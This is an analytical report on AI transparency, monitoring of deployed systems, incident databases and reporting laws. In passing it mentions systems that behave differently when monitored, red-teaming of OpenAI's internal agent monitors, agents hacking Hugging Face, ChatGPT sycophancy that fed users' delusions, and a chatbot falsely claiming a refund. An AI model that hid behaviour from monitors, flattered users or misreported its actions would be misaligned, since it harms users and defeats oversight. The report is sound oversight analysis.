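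A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress has the same emphasis. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department, examine developers and their models periodically, and report within 72 hours certain imminent dangers involving biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control.

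The draft lets a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends stronger independence and values evaluators with no commercial or contractual ties to developers. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even when the fee is fixed. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could appoint the evaluators and pay them from it. The industry would still bear the cost, but companies would not choose their own evaluators.

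### Evaluation scripts and shared result formats

A runnable script contains the prompts, settings and scoring code behind a published result. An outsider can use it to repeat a developer's bias test on the same model, or run the test on a rival's model for a fair comparison. The Transparency Index's criteria include publishing such material for tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish too little for anyone to reproduce their results.

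Developers could publish the code with a sample of the questions and let an independent evaluator run the rest, which would keep the rest out of later models' training data. Free programs such as CodeCarbon use the hardware and running time to estimate emissions from energy use. A developer could run one during training and publish the log, which would be much harder to dispute than a single total.

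Results are also scattered. Developers' fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared about six to 18 months after theirs. A buyer who read only the release reports would have missed them. Reuel and colleagues propose standard templates and a shared place to collect results. As a start, their public dataset records each model's version and size, who did the evaluation, and each result's source, date and a score for how detailed it is.

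A useful template would also require developers to explain each blank. "Not measured", "measured but not published" and "does not apply" mean different things to a buyer, but release reports currently give no information in any of these cases. Some interviewees warned that templates must be practical. A short form with a few compulsory entries, as in FLARE-AI, would probably work better than a long one that small developers ignore.

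### Disclosure duties and the five-step roadmap

Voluntary measures depend on the same incentives that produced the zeros, so the case for legal duties is strongest for facts that outsiders can't measure. The evidence that existing rules help is weak. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than others, mostly on topics such as usage policies. More open companies may also have been more likely to sign.

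In the United States, the main proposals concern other dangers. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would make large developers disclose "catastrophic" risks and bar states from regulating model development for three years. A law limited to such risks would not require developers to report water use or data workers' pay, and the three-year bar could stop states from requiring it.

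The Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. Private disclosure makes sense for an unrepaired security hole, but it does little to help a town that wants to know how much water a data centre will use.

The OECD-published roadmap is broader, though its opinions are its authors' own and not the OECD's. Its five steps are to:

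1. balance standard tests with tests adapted to languages, cultures and uses
2. test throughout a system's life
3. build a supporting profession of qualified examiners who can explain results to ordinary users
4. fit tests to each organisation's role, from the model's developer to the company that deploys it
5. develop tests through an efficient process open to industry, governments, researchers and civil society

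These steps address several gaps in model testing, and the third would make independent evaluation more credible. But the roadmap has no deadlines and leaves open who should pay. It also mostly covers how systems perform, so a government could complete all five steps and still not know how training a model affected the local water supply. It would also need to require disclosures about energy, water and labour.

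### Developers' objections

Security is a strong reason to withhold some information. Publicly describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any central collection of flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, and a developer can reasonably delay publication until it has repaired the flaw. Security concerns don't obviously justify withholding average wages or last year's water use.

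Trade secrets are harder to judge, because the amount of computing power behind a model, and how a company divides it among teams, could help a rival work out the company's methods. Energy figures would reveal some of the same information, since energy use rises with computing power. A company could report energy in broad ranges, or as a total for all its models, and give exact figures to an auditor bound by confidentiality. IBM's score of 95 shows that one business can disclose almost everything on the index's list, but IBM may have fewer valuable secrets than a company developing frontier models.

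Reuel and colleagues warn that the cost of new duties could fall hardest on small developers and on organisations in poorer countries. The burden seems manageable for at least some smaller firms, since AI21 Labs and Writer both scored far above Google and OpenAI on the index. A duty could still apply first to the largest developers and require only a few basic figures from the rest.

Liability is the hardest objection to answer, because a published test that reveals discrimination could become evidence in a lawsuit. One interviewee described the wish to "reduce risk surface" as a motive for testing, but the same wish can discourage publication. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft that would make lawsuits easier, which could give developers more reason to find and fix faults but also more reason not to record them.

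Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers who report in good faith, separate from the safe harbour for outside testers. This protection would need narrow limits. If publishing a bad result shielded a company from claims by the people it harmed, companies could publish such results just to limit their liability. A better rule would stop courts from treating the decision to test and publish as an admission of fault, while leaving the company liable for any harm it failed to prevent.

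## What operators see when they monitor a deployed system

Some of the facts that companies hesitate to publish come from tests, but others emerge only once people use a product. Most of the records that could reveal the latter belong to the operator, the company that runs the product. The operator may have developed the model itself, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, or built an application on another company's model.

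*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) compiles what practitioners and researchers find hard about monitoring these systems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency.

### From a log entry to an action

Suppose an airline has a chatbot that can issue refunds. For each conversation, the airline's software can log the customer's messages, the chatbot's replies, the model version and any retrieved documents. It can also log each tool action, such as a £180 refund, along with how long it took and any errors. The tool log is important because the chatbot may write "I've refunded you" when no refund was made.

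Automatic classifiers then score each conversation for each kind of harm they cover, such as fraud or threats. The airline chooses a threshold, and its software blocks conversations that score above it or queues them for a person to read. Simple rules can do some of this work, such as flagging every refund over £500. A careful operator also gives reviewers a random sample of unflagged conversations, because otherwise it has little chance of learning what the classifiers miss.

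Reviewers decide whether each flag is right, but an operator may have far too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

OpenAI's response depends on the harm. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that if someone asks ChatGPT for material that sexualises children, the app shows a warning, directs the user to specialised support and suspends the account for 24 hours. Repeat offenders risk losing the account permanently. OpenAI can also end chats that fixate on violence, and it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for that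 number. If the number doubles next quarter, the reason could be more dangerous users, more users of every kind or a lower threshold for making a referral.

### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025. Their report lists 33, 26 and 157 participants, which adds up to 216, but it gives the total as more than 250. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the papers' findings and the participants' comments into six categories.

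| Category | What an operator might measure | Gaps and barriers in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of answers that are correct | No agreed baselines or alarm thresholds; few tools for comparing models; no correct answers to check against; slow decline; the work of long-term tracking |
| Operations | Speed, errors, downtime | Logs scattered over many machines; hidden costs such as human labour |
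| Human factors | Whether users understand the answers and how far they rely on them | Little knowledge of who users are, what they want and how they change; neglected usage data; feedback that is hard to collect |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Systems that behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Breaches of laws and terms of use | Little tracking of breaches of terms; rules that vary by place and keep changing |
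| Large-scale impacts | Effects on the well-being of many people | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs that miss widespread harm; models that people download and run themselves |

The report doesn't rate the tools in each category, but its evidence suggests that operations tools are the most mature. Software engineers were already settling on automated monitoring by 2008, and later extended it to machine learning. An operator can now choose among many commercial and free products. Response time is also easy to monitor because it has a unit and nobody disputes the reading.

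For functionality, practitioners mostly know what they want to check and are looking for better methods of checking it. For security, operators have filters for familiar attacks but lack good ways to detect a system that hides its behaviour from a monitor. Such hiding is the deployed version of evaluation awareness. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the findings, lists methods for detecting deception as underexplored.

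The same concern applies to agents that work inside AI companies. In a review published by METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents as of July 2026. OpenAI was changing the system during the review. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the later version, which has several layers and is meant to let staff step in before an incident gets worse.

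Practitioners are often still working out what to check when they monitor compliance. One workshop participant said that many organisations don't look for people who adapt models to produce child sexual abuse material, although terms of use commonly forbid it. There are hardly any established tools for monitoring human factors and large-scale impacts. Participants wanted to know whether a system's users were children, doctors or elderly people, since the same mistake can be trivial for one group and dangerous for another. They also asked how to monitor sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

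The amount of discussion a category receives is a poor guide to how much work it needs. Operations and compliance both received relatively little attention in the workshops and papers. For operations, this is probably because the tools work, but that can't be the reason for compliance. Coverage of large-scale impacts is thin partly because the report is limited to AI systems and the components they interact with, not broader economic and social trends. The report's evidence consists of comments and excerpts, so it can show that a problem exists but not how many operators have it.

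Rao and colleagues list open questions about monitoring, including who should do it, who should repair a fault, whether monitoring should depend on risk, how to divide the work between software and people, and how often to monitor. The frequency should depend on how quickly a harm can grow. An agent that moves money needs a check before each large payment, while a weekly check may be enough for the quality of a chatbot's travel advice. The operator of a companion app would have to follow its users for months to find out whether the app makes them lonelier.

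Cost limits monitoring. One participant said that companies have no incentive to build it unless their customers will pay for it. A customer who buys an AI tool for sensitive work should therefore write the required checks into the contract, or the supplier may treat them as an optional extra.

### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

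| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or 0.94%. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × w)

Here h is the share of conversations that are harmful, c is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches, and w is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. Catching every harmful conversation would raise the share of correct flags only to 0.99%. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to reduce wrong flags from one in 100 harmless conversations to about one in 10,500.

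If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, the queue takes about 336 hours to review, or three and a half hours for each harmful conversation found. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than eight weeks. That delay might be acceptable in a fraud investigation but could be fatal for someone writing about suicide.

Because most flags are false positives, an operator can automate mild responses but should keep severe ones, such as a report to the police, for cases that a person has checked. If each conversation comes from a different account, automatically closing every flagged account would punish about 105 innocent people for each guilty one. Showing every flagged user a helpline number would do much less harm.

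Adding another classifier can shorten the queue. Suppose it examines only the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. About 86 harmful and 500 harmless conversations remain, so nearly 15% of the flags are right, but the system misses about ten more harmful conversations. The benefit will be smaller if the two classifiers make the same mistakes, which is likely if their developers trained them on similar examples. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST research post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, leaves open the question of how and when to use AI to monitor AI.

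A classifier's test results can hide the problem completely. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, the classifier in this example would raise 95 correct flags and one false one, so 99% of its flags would be right. That percentage differs from the one in live use only because the share of harmful material differs. This is a good reason to report results from live use separately, as OpenAI (2026) does in the model card for its new classifier of child sexual abuse images.

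That classifier gives each image a score to guide human reviewers. Technopolis News reports that in early trials at partner companies it found just as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags, and that each flag was twice as likely to be right. The second result largely follows from the first, since finding the same number of images with 52% as many flags makes each flag 1.92 times as likely to be right. Nearly halving the queue helps reviewers, particularly with such disturbing material. But these figures don't show how many abusive images the classifier missed, or whether the share of correct flags rose from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 77%.

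Misses are the hardest part to measure in live use. In the example, the nearly one million unflagged conversations include five harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them. The operator would learn more by sampling heavily from conversations just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and by regularly running the classifier on examples that experts have already labelled. Neither method would help with a kind of harm that the classifier was not built to detect and the experts were not asked to look for.

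### When nobody is looking for the harm

In 2025, ChatGPT had become more flattering, and some people talked to it for hours a day while it encouraged their delusions. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and found that the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress or signs of self-harm. One of the first warnings came from users who emailed the chief executive about their extraordinary conversations. The reporters uncovered nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital, and three died.

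OpenAI had usage data before it updated ChatGPT in April 2025, but the data favoured the wrong version. The company had tried several candidates on some of its users, who preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users too much, but OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days after users complained. Staff then found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked, so the approval that the metrics had correctly measured was part of the problem.

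OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm. After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Small errors can greatly change such estimates. If the analysis wrongly flagged 0.05% of healthy users, about 70% of the possible psychosis and mania cases would be false alarms. If it missed subtle cases, the true number could be higher.

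A random sample could have revealed the problem earlier. At a rate of 0.07%, 10,000 randomly chosen users would include about seven with these signs. Reviewers might notice them if their instructions included a list of known harms and an open question, such as whether anything in the conversation seemed worrying. At ten minutes per user, the review would take about 1,700 hours, which is expensive for a small firm but not for a company with 800 million weekly users.

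The stronger objection is privacy, because reviewers would have to read the conversations of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people already read ChatGPT prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these chats contain sensitive personal information. Even with names removed, someone who describes a divorce, an illness and a small town may be easy to identify. Automated summaries of many conversations expose less, but they lose details that would help a reviewer recognise an unfamiliar harm. A reasonable compromise is to give a few trained reviewers access to a small random sample, bar them from using it for anything else and delete it soon afterwards.

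### Faults that no single conversation reveals

Even a reviewer who reads a whole conversation may be unable to tell whether the answer was right. If a chatbot gives wrong tax advice, the user may discover the error only a year later, and may never tell the operator. Rao and colleagues found that the correct answers needed to check live systems are often late, expensive or unavailable. Asking users is a weak substitute. Workshop participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and HH showed that positive feedback can be misleading too. A better method is to pay experts to determine the right answers for a small random sample, concentrating on topics where mistakes would do the most harm.

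An alarm designed for sudden faults can miss slow decline, or drift. Suppose an operator compares accuracy each week with the week before and investigates any fall of more than one percentage point. If accuracy falls by 0.2 points a week, the alarm will never sound, even though accuracy will fall by more than ten points in a year. Comparing each week with a fixed starting point would trigger the same alarm within six weeks.

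The operator must also find out what has drifted. The supplier may have changed the model, or users may have started to ask harder questions. Asking the system the same set of questions every week can distinguish these. If its results on that set fall, something in the system has changed. If they hold steady while live accuracy falls, people are probably asking different questions. One participant raised the possibility that using the system also changes how people behave. They might check its answers less often as they come to trust it, so the same error rate would do more harm.

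Some faults are visible only across many decisions. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and an AI system shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women. Each rejection may come with a plausible reason, so a reviewer who reads them one by one could approve them all. The difference appears only in the totals for each sex, which the employer can calculate only if it has recorded each applicant's sex. Privacy rules that keep such details out of the log can protect applicants but also hide discrimination. The employer could store this information separately and let an auditor see only the totals.

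Other harms happen outside the product. A scammer can copy a letter from a chatbot into an email, and the chatbot's operator will have no record of the victim. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, many participants left a relevant condition out of their answers even though the chatbot had mentioned it. A log would have shown a helpful conversation. To learn what users did with the advice, an operator would have had to follow up with at least a sample of them.

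### Logs that different companies hold

When one company builds an application on another's model, each may have only part of the evidence. The supplier can record the text that passes through its model and knows when it changed the model. The builder is more likely to know who the user is and what happened after the model answered. If a travel company's chatbot invents a refund policy, the supplier may have a record of a fluent answer, but the travel company has the real policy to check it against.

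Splitting a task between applications can hide misuse. A scammer might use one application to write a letter, another to translate it and a third to build a fake website. Each application's developer would see only an ordinary request. If all three applications use the same model, the model's supplier receives all three requests, but through separate business customers and with nothing to show that they came from one person.

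Sharing complete logs would solve this, but the logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and suppliers often promise business customers that their data will stay private. Instead, both companies could record the same random reference number for each request. After a serious complaint, they could match the relevant entries without sharing the rest. Even these numbers need protection, because times and details of activity can identify a person without a name, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

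Agents make monitoring harder because one agent may use several companies' tools in a single task, and there is no standard way to identify it to all of them. If several agents work on different machines, delays between the machines make it impossible to record what every agent is doing at the same instant. Employers may also miss some AI use entirely, because staff can use AI tools through personal accounts that the employer doesn't monitor.

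### Downloaded models and watermarks

A developer's monitoring stops when someone downloads a model's weights and runs the model on their own computer. The developer can count downloads from its own site, but it receives no prompts, outputs or error reports unless the user chooses to send them. It also can't recall the copies. A participant in the NIST workshops described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

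This privacy is also a reason to use open-weight models. A hospital may prefer a downloaded model because patient records never leave its computers, and it can still monitor the model with its own classifiers and reviews. But whoever runs the model decides whether anyone monitors it, which works well for a responsible hospital but lets a criminal go unmonitored. Companies that rent out open-weight models can monitor their own customers, but someone who wants to avoid this can buy the hardware to run a model themselves.

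One way to look for a system's output after it has left the product is to watermark it with a hidden pattern that software can detect. For text, software can use a secret key to favour about half of the possible words at each step. A 200-word text by a person would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take seven. A watermarked text might contain 130, which is too many to be a plausible accident.

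If someone rewrites half the words, the expected number of favoured words falls to about 115. About one in 50 ordinary texts would reach that number by chance, so a school that checked 1,000 honest essays at that threshold would wrongly accuse about 20 students.

Rao and colleagues cite one paper that finds hostile users can easily remove watermarks from AI-generated text, and another that finds watermarks too unreliable to establish who is accountable for an agent's actions. Watermarks can still help label output from people who aren't trying to hide its origin. Someone running an open-weight model can often switch the watermark off, so text without one could have come from a person or a machine. A watermark does indicate that text probably came from a particular system, but not whether the text is being used for something harmful, such as a scam.

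## Incident reports and usage data open to outsiders

Outsiders can rarely see an operator's logs, but they can consult public collections of incidents, which draw mostly on news reports, and the usage data that companies and volunteers release.

### How the AI Incident Database decides what to record

A small non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, and the non-profit tells people to do so even when they doubt that the event qualifies. Editors then apply the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, adequate evidence, and harm or near harm that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the system. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

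Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It counts if a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

To avoid duplicates, the editors separate reports from incidents. Ten articles and a lawsuit about one death count as one incident with 11 reports. A separate event with the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm is a "variant". But the editors may record both a scam campaign and one notable fraud within it, so the total depends partly on how they divide events into incidents.

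Incident numbers had reached 1618 in the batch that ended in July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). There were more than 5,000 underlying reports by January, all annotated by hand on a budget that *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes as tight.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a much larger collection. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 entries in September 2026. It includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents. One hazard that month was a warning by the head of the Australian bank ANZ that AI could cause large job cuts.

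The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how, as of 2025, the monitor creates these entries from news articles without anyone submitting them. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same event, and the monitor takes the groups that concern AI. A small language model discards irrelevant events, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries to determine whether they should be merged.

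The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. It can also group articles incorrectly. One entry from September 2026 combines the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. Two others, dated a day apart, both describe misuse of Anthropic's models by groups that include one in Yemen, and probably come from the same company disclosure. The OECD also gives two different figures for the monitor's average daily output, 10 and 30.

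### Why the counts are not rates

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × chance that a harm is recorded

Suppose that chatbot A has a billion conversations and 40 recorded incidents, while chatbot B has 50 million conversations and four. Judged by incident counts, A looks ten times as dangerous, but B has twice as many incidents per conversation. If journalists are also five times as likely to report a harm when it involves A, B's true rate is ten times A's. Neither collection includes how often each system is used or how likely a harm is to be recorded, so neither can support such a comparison.

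The chance that an incident is recorded varies enormously. Of the 25 political entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. The search preserved cases that outsiders would otherwise have missed, but the count cannot be used to tell whether Kosovo has more fake videos than its neighbours.

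Press interest also shifts over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's entries into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage relative to others while some lose it. Coverage of a theme can fall because the harm has become rarer or because the press has lost interest.

Harms are easiest to record when they leave a visible victim and evidence. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 329 of 426 malicious-use incidents from the AI Incident Database under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Unlike a fraud victim, who knows that money is missing, a rejected job applicant may never learn that software rejected them. Only five of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch concern employment, pricing or profiling.

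Slow and widespread harms are also hard to record because the database requires a specific event. Under its rules, a study that reports a pattern without identifying cases is an "issue" rather than an incident. OpenAI's estimate that 560,000 users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania would therefore add no incidents. Participants in NIST's workshops described this kind of gap in incident logs.

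### From a conversation to a court file

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also claim that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human feeling to make users dependent. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed on 23 October. Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

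OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*). The company also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

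The average is a weak answer to the allegations. If 99% of teenagers used ChatGPT for 12 minutes a day and 1% used it for five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes, and the states' case is about the 1%. To address it, OpenAI would have to publish how many teenagers spend several hours a day on ChatGPT and what share of their conversations involves self-harm.

A better defence is that the product has changed. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media has found that some of its protections don't work as intended. Incident records can't show whether the current version is safer, because a record filed under "ChatGPT" may describe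 a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

The cases became known mainly because someone already had a reason to look. The states rely on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's own admissions about its agents. Families and users brought private suits. In Florida, prosecutors read the conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of shooting people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The AI Incident Database added that case as Incident 1487 more than a year after the shooting. The database files incidents by the date they happened, so its count for 2025 was still rising in 2026, and a chart of incidents by year will make the latest year look safer than it was.

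The two collections can also count a lawsuit differently. Incident 1535 concerns Alice Carrier, a Montreal web developer who died by suicide in July 2025. The suit by a Canadian mother described in Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* appears to concern the same death. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the suit is another report on an existing incident. In the OECD's monitor, news of a suit filed that long after the death could easily become a new entry. The Texas suit, filed nine days after the other eight, could also produce a new entry there without any new victim.

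### Conversations that users volunteer

Usage data could supply the missing number of uses and show what ordinary conversations look like. The most open dataset of this kind is WildChat, which Wenting Zhao and colleagues released in 2024. They offered free access to OpenAI's models through a public web page, asked visitors for permission to record and publish their conversations, and collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They removed personal details that software could detect and replaced IP addresses with codes.

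Anyone can read the conversations, relabel them and dispute a finding, which is impossible with a company's private logs. But the visitors were unusual. The page was on Hugging Face, a site for people who build AI models, so programmers and enthusiasts probably found it first. It also required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to ask things they wouldn't ask under their own name. Software flagged more than 10% of user messages on this page as toxic, but the share could be far lower for a school's chatbot. The models are also several generations old, and people ask newer systems to do different things.

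Data from volunteers is especially likely to miss the harms in the lawsuits, because someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to choose a chatbot that warns that it will publish the conversation.

### Reports that companies make from private conversations

Companies have far more data but can't publish it. Anthropic's answer is Clio, a method that it described in December 2024. Clio works in four steps:

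1. A model reads each conversation and extracts features such as the topic and the user's request, leaving out personal details.
2. Software turns these summaries into numbers and groups similar ones.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, again without personal details. Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts.
4. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

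Clio lets analysts notice kinds of use that nobody had thought to search for, which ordinary classifiers can't do. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam whose individual conversations looked harmless. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, it recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. Its accuracy is probably lower on real conversations, which are messier.

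The rule that protects privacy also hides rare harms. If a dangerous pattern appears in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of a million will contain about ten examples. Clio would probably drop a group that small or merge it into a larger one with a harmless title. It is therefore better suited to describing common uses than to finding unfamiliar harms early.

Miller and Tang took the usage data they compared with benchmarks from Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses Clio to match conversations to O*NET tasks. Outsiders can reanalyse the resulting percentages, which Anthropic publishes, but can't check whether Clio matched a conversation to the right task.

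OpenAI's largest usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), used models to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, so that no researcher read them. The team checked the classifiers' labels against human labels on conversations from WildChat. This check is useful and an outsider could repeat it, but it doesn't show how well the classifiers work on ChatGPT's own users.

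Usage figures depend heavily on which product is studied. Programming made up about 4% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's study, while computing and mathematical tasks made up 37% of use in Anthropic's first Economic Index. The categories differ, but not enough to explain the gap. Miller and Tang's ranking of what people need would have been quite different with OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's study also puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, which is more than 47 million a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of roughly 2.5 billion. The study left out users who said they were under 18 and people who had opted out of having their chats used for training. There may be good privacy reasons for these exclusions, but they mean the study can't be used to check what OpenAI now says about teenagers.

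### Asking people instead

A survey can reach people company studies exclude. In autumn 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 1,458 American teenagers about chatbots, and 64% said they used them. Surveys cover every product at once, including downloaded models that send no data. Researchers can also ask what happened after the conversation, such as whether a person followed the advice. Outsiders can usually inspect the questions and the weighting, and sometimes the anonymised answers.

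Surveys rely on self-reports, but people misjudge how long they spend on their phones and may not admit to a romance with a chatbot. Someone with a delusion won't report it as one. Surveys can also be too small to track rare problems. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, a survey of 1,458 people would include about one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it couldn't show whether the rate had doubled.

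Surveys and logs have different weaknesses, so combining them helps. Researchers could recruit a random sample of people, ask them to export and donate their chat histories, and question them over several months. Some would refuse to share their histories, but researchers could at least use the survey to see how they differed from those who agreed.

### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to tell the AI Office about serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health that a model contributed to. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that follow it: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A separate reporting duty, which takes effect later, covers high-risk systems such as hiring tools.

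Since January 2026, California's law on frontier models has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. New York's similar law will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

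The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. California's definition covers stolen model weights and loss of control that lead to death or injury, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. One teenager's suicide encouraged by a chatbot would normally not qualify. In the EU, the same death could be reportable, but only if the company learned of it and accepted that its model played a part.

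Another California law addresses the harms in the lawsuits more directly. From July 2027, it requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Like OpenAI's count of referrals to law enforcement, this number will be hard to interpret without a baseline. Requiring operators to report the number of users and conversations as well would add very little work, since they already have both.

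Outsiders will see little of what companies file. The EU reports go to regulators, and California exempts its reports from public records requests, although it will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Secrecy is reasonable while a security hole is unrepaired, but once an incident is over and the fault is repaired, regulators could publish the type of system, the harm and the cause without naming a victim.

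### Learning from near misses

Aviation has a well-tested way to collect reports of mistakes that did no damage. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. NASA cannot punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

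A near-miss reporting scheme for AI could work well for professionals, because a nurse who catches a wrong dose in an AI summary, or an engineer who stops an agent before it deletes a database, knows that something nearly went wrong. The scheme should also accept cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, which the AI Incident Database usually leaves out, because a safeguard that triggers every day is a warning sign. It would do much less for chatbot users who don't realise they are being misled. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

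### A common format and access for researchers

The OECD has developed a reporting framework with 29 criteria so that countries can describe incidents in the same way. A common format would make duplicates easier to find, especially if every report about an event carried the same case number, but it would still miss incidents that nobody reported. The format should record the model's version and an estimate of how many people used the system, because the present collections are hard to interpret without them.

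Researchers need usage data to study harms that are common but less severe. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent by letting vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. A researcher studying a chatbot could send a classifier to the company, which would run it on a random sample of conversations inside its own systems and return only totals. An independent auditor would check the sample and some of the labels. The researcher could then learn, without reading any conversations, how often teenagers discuss self-harm late at night.

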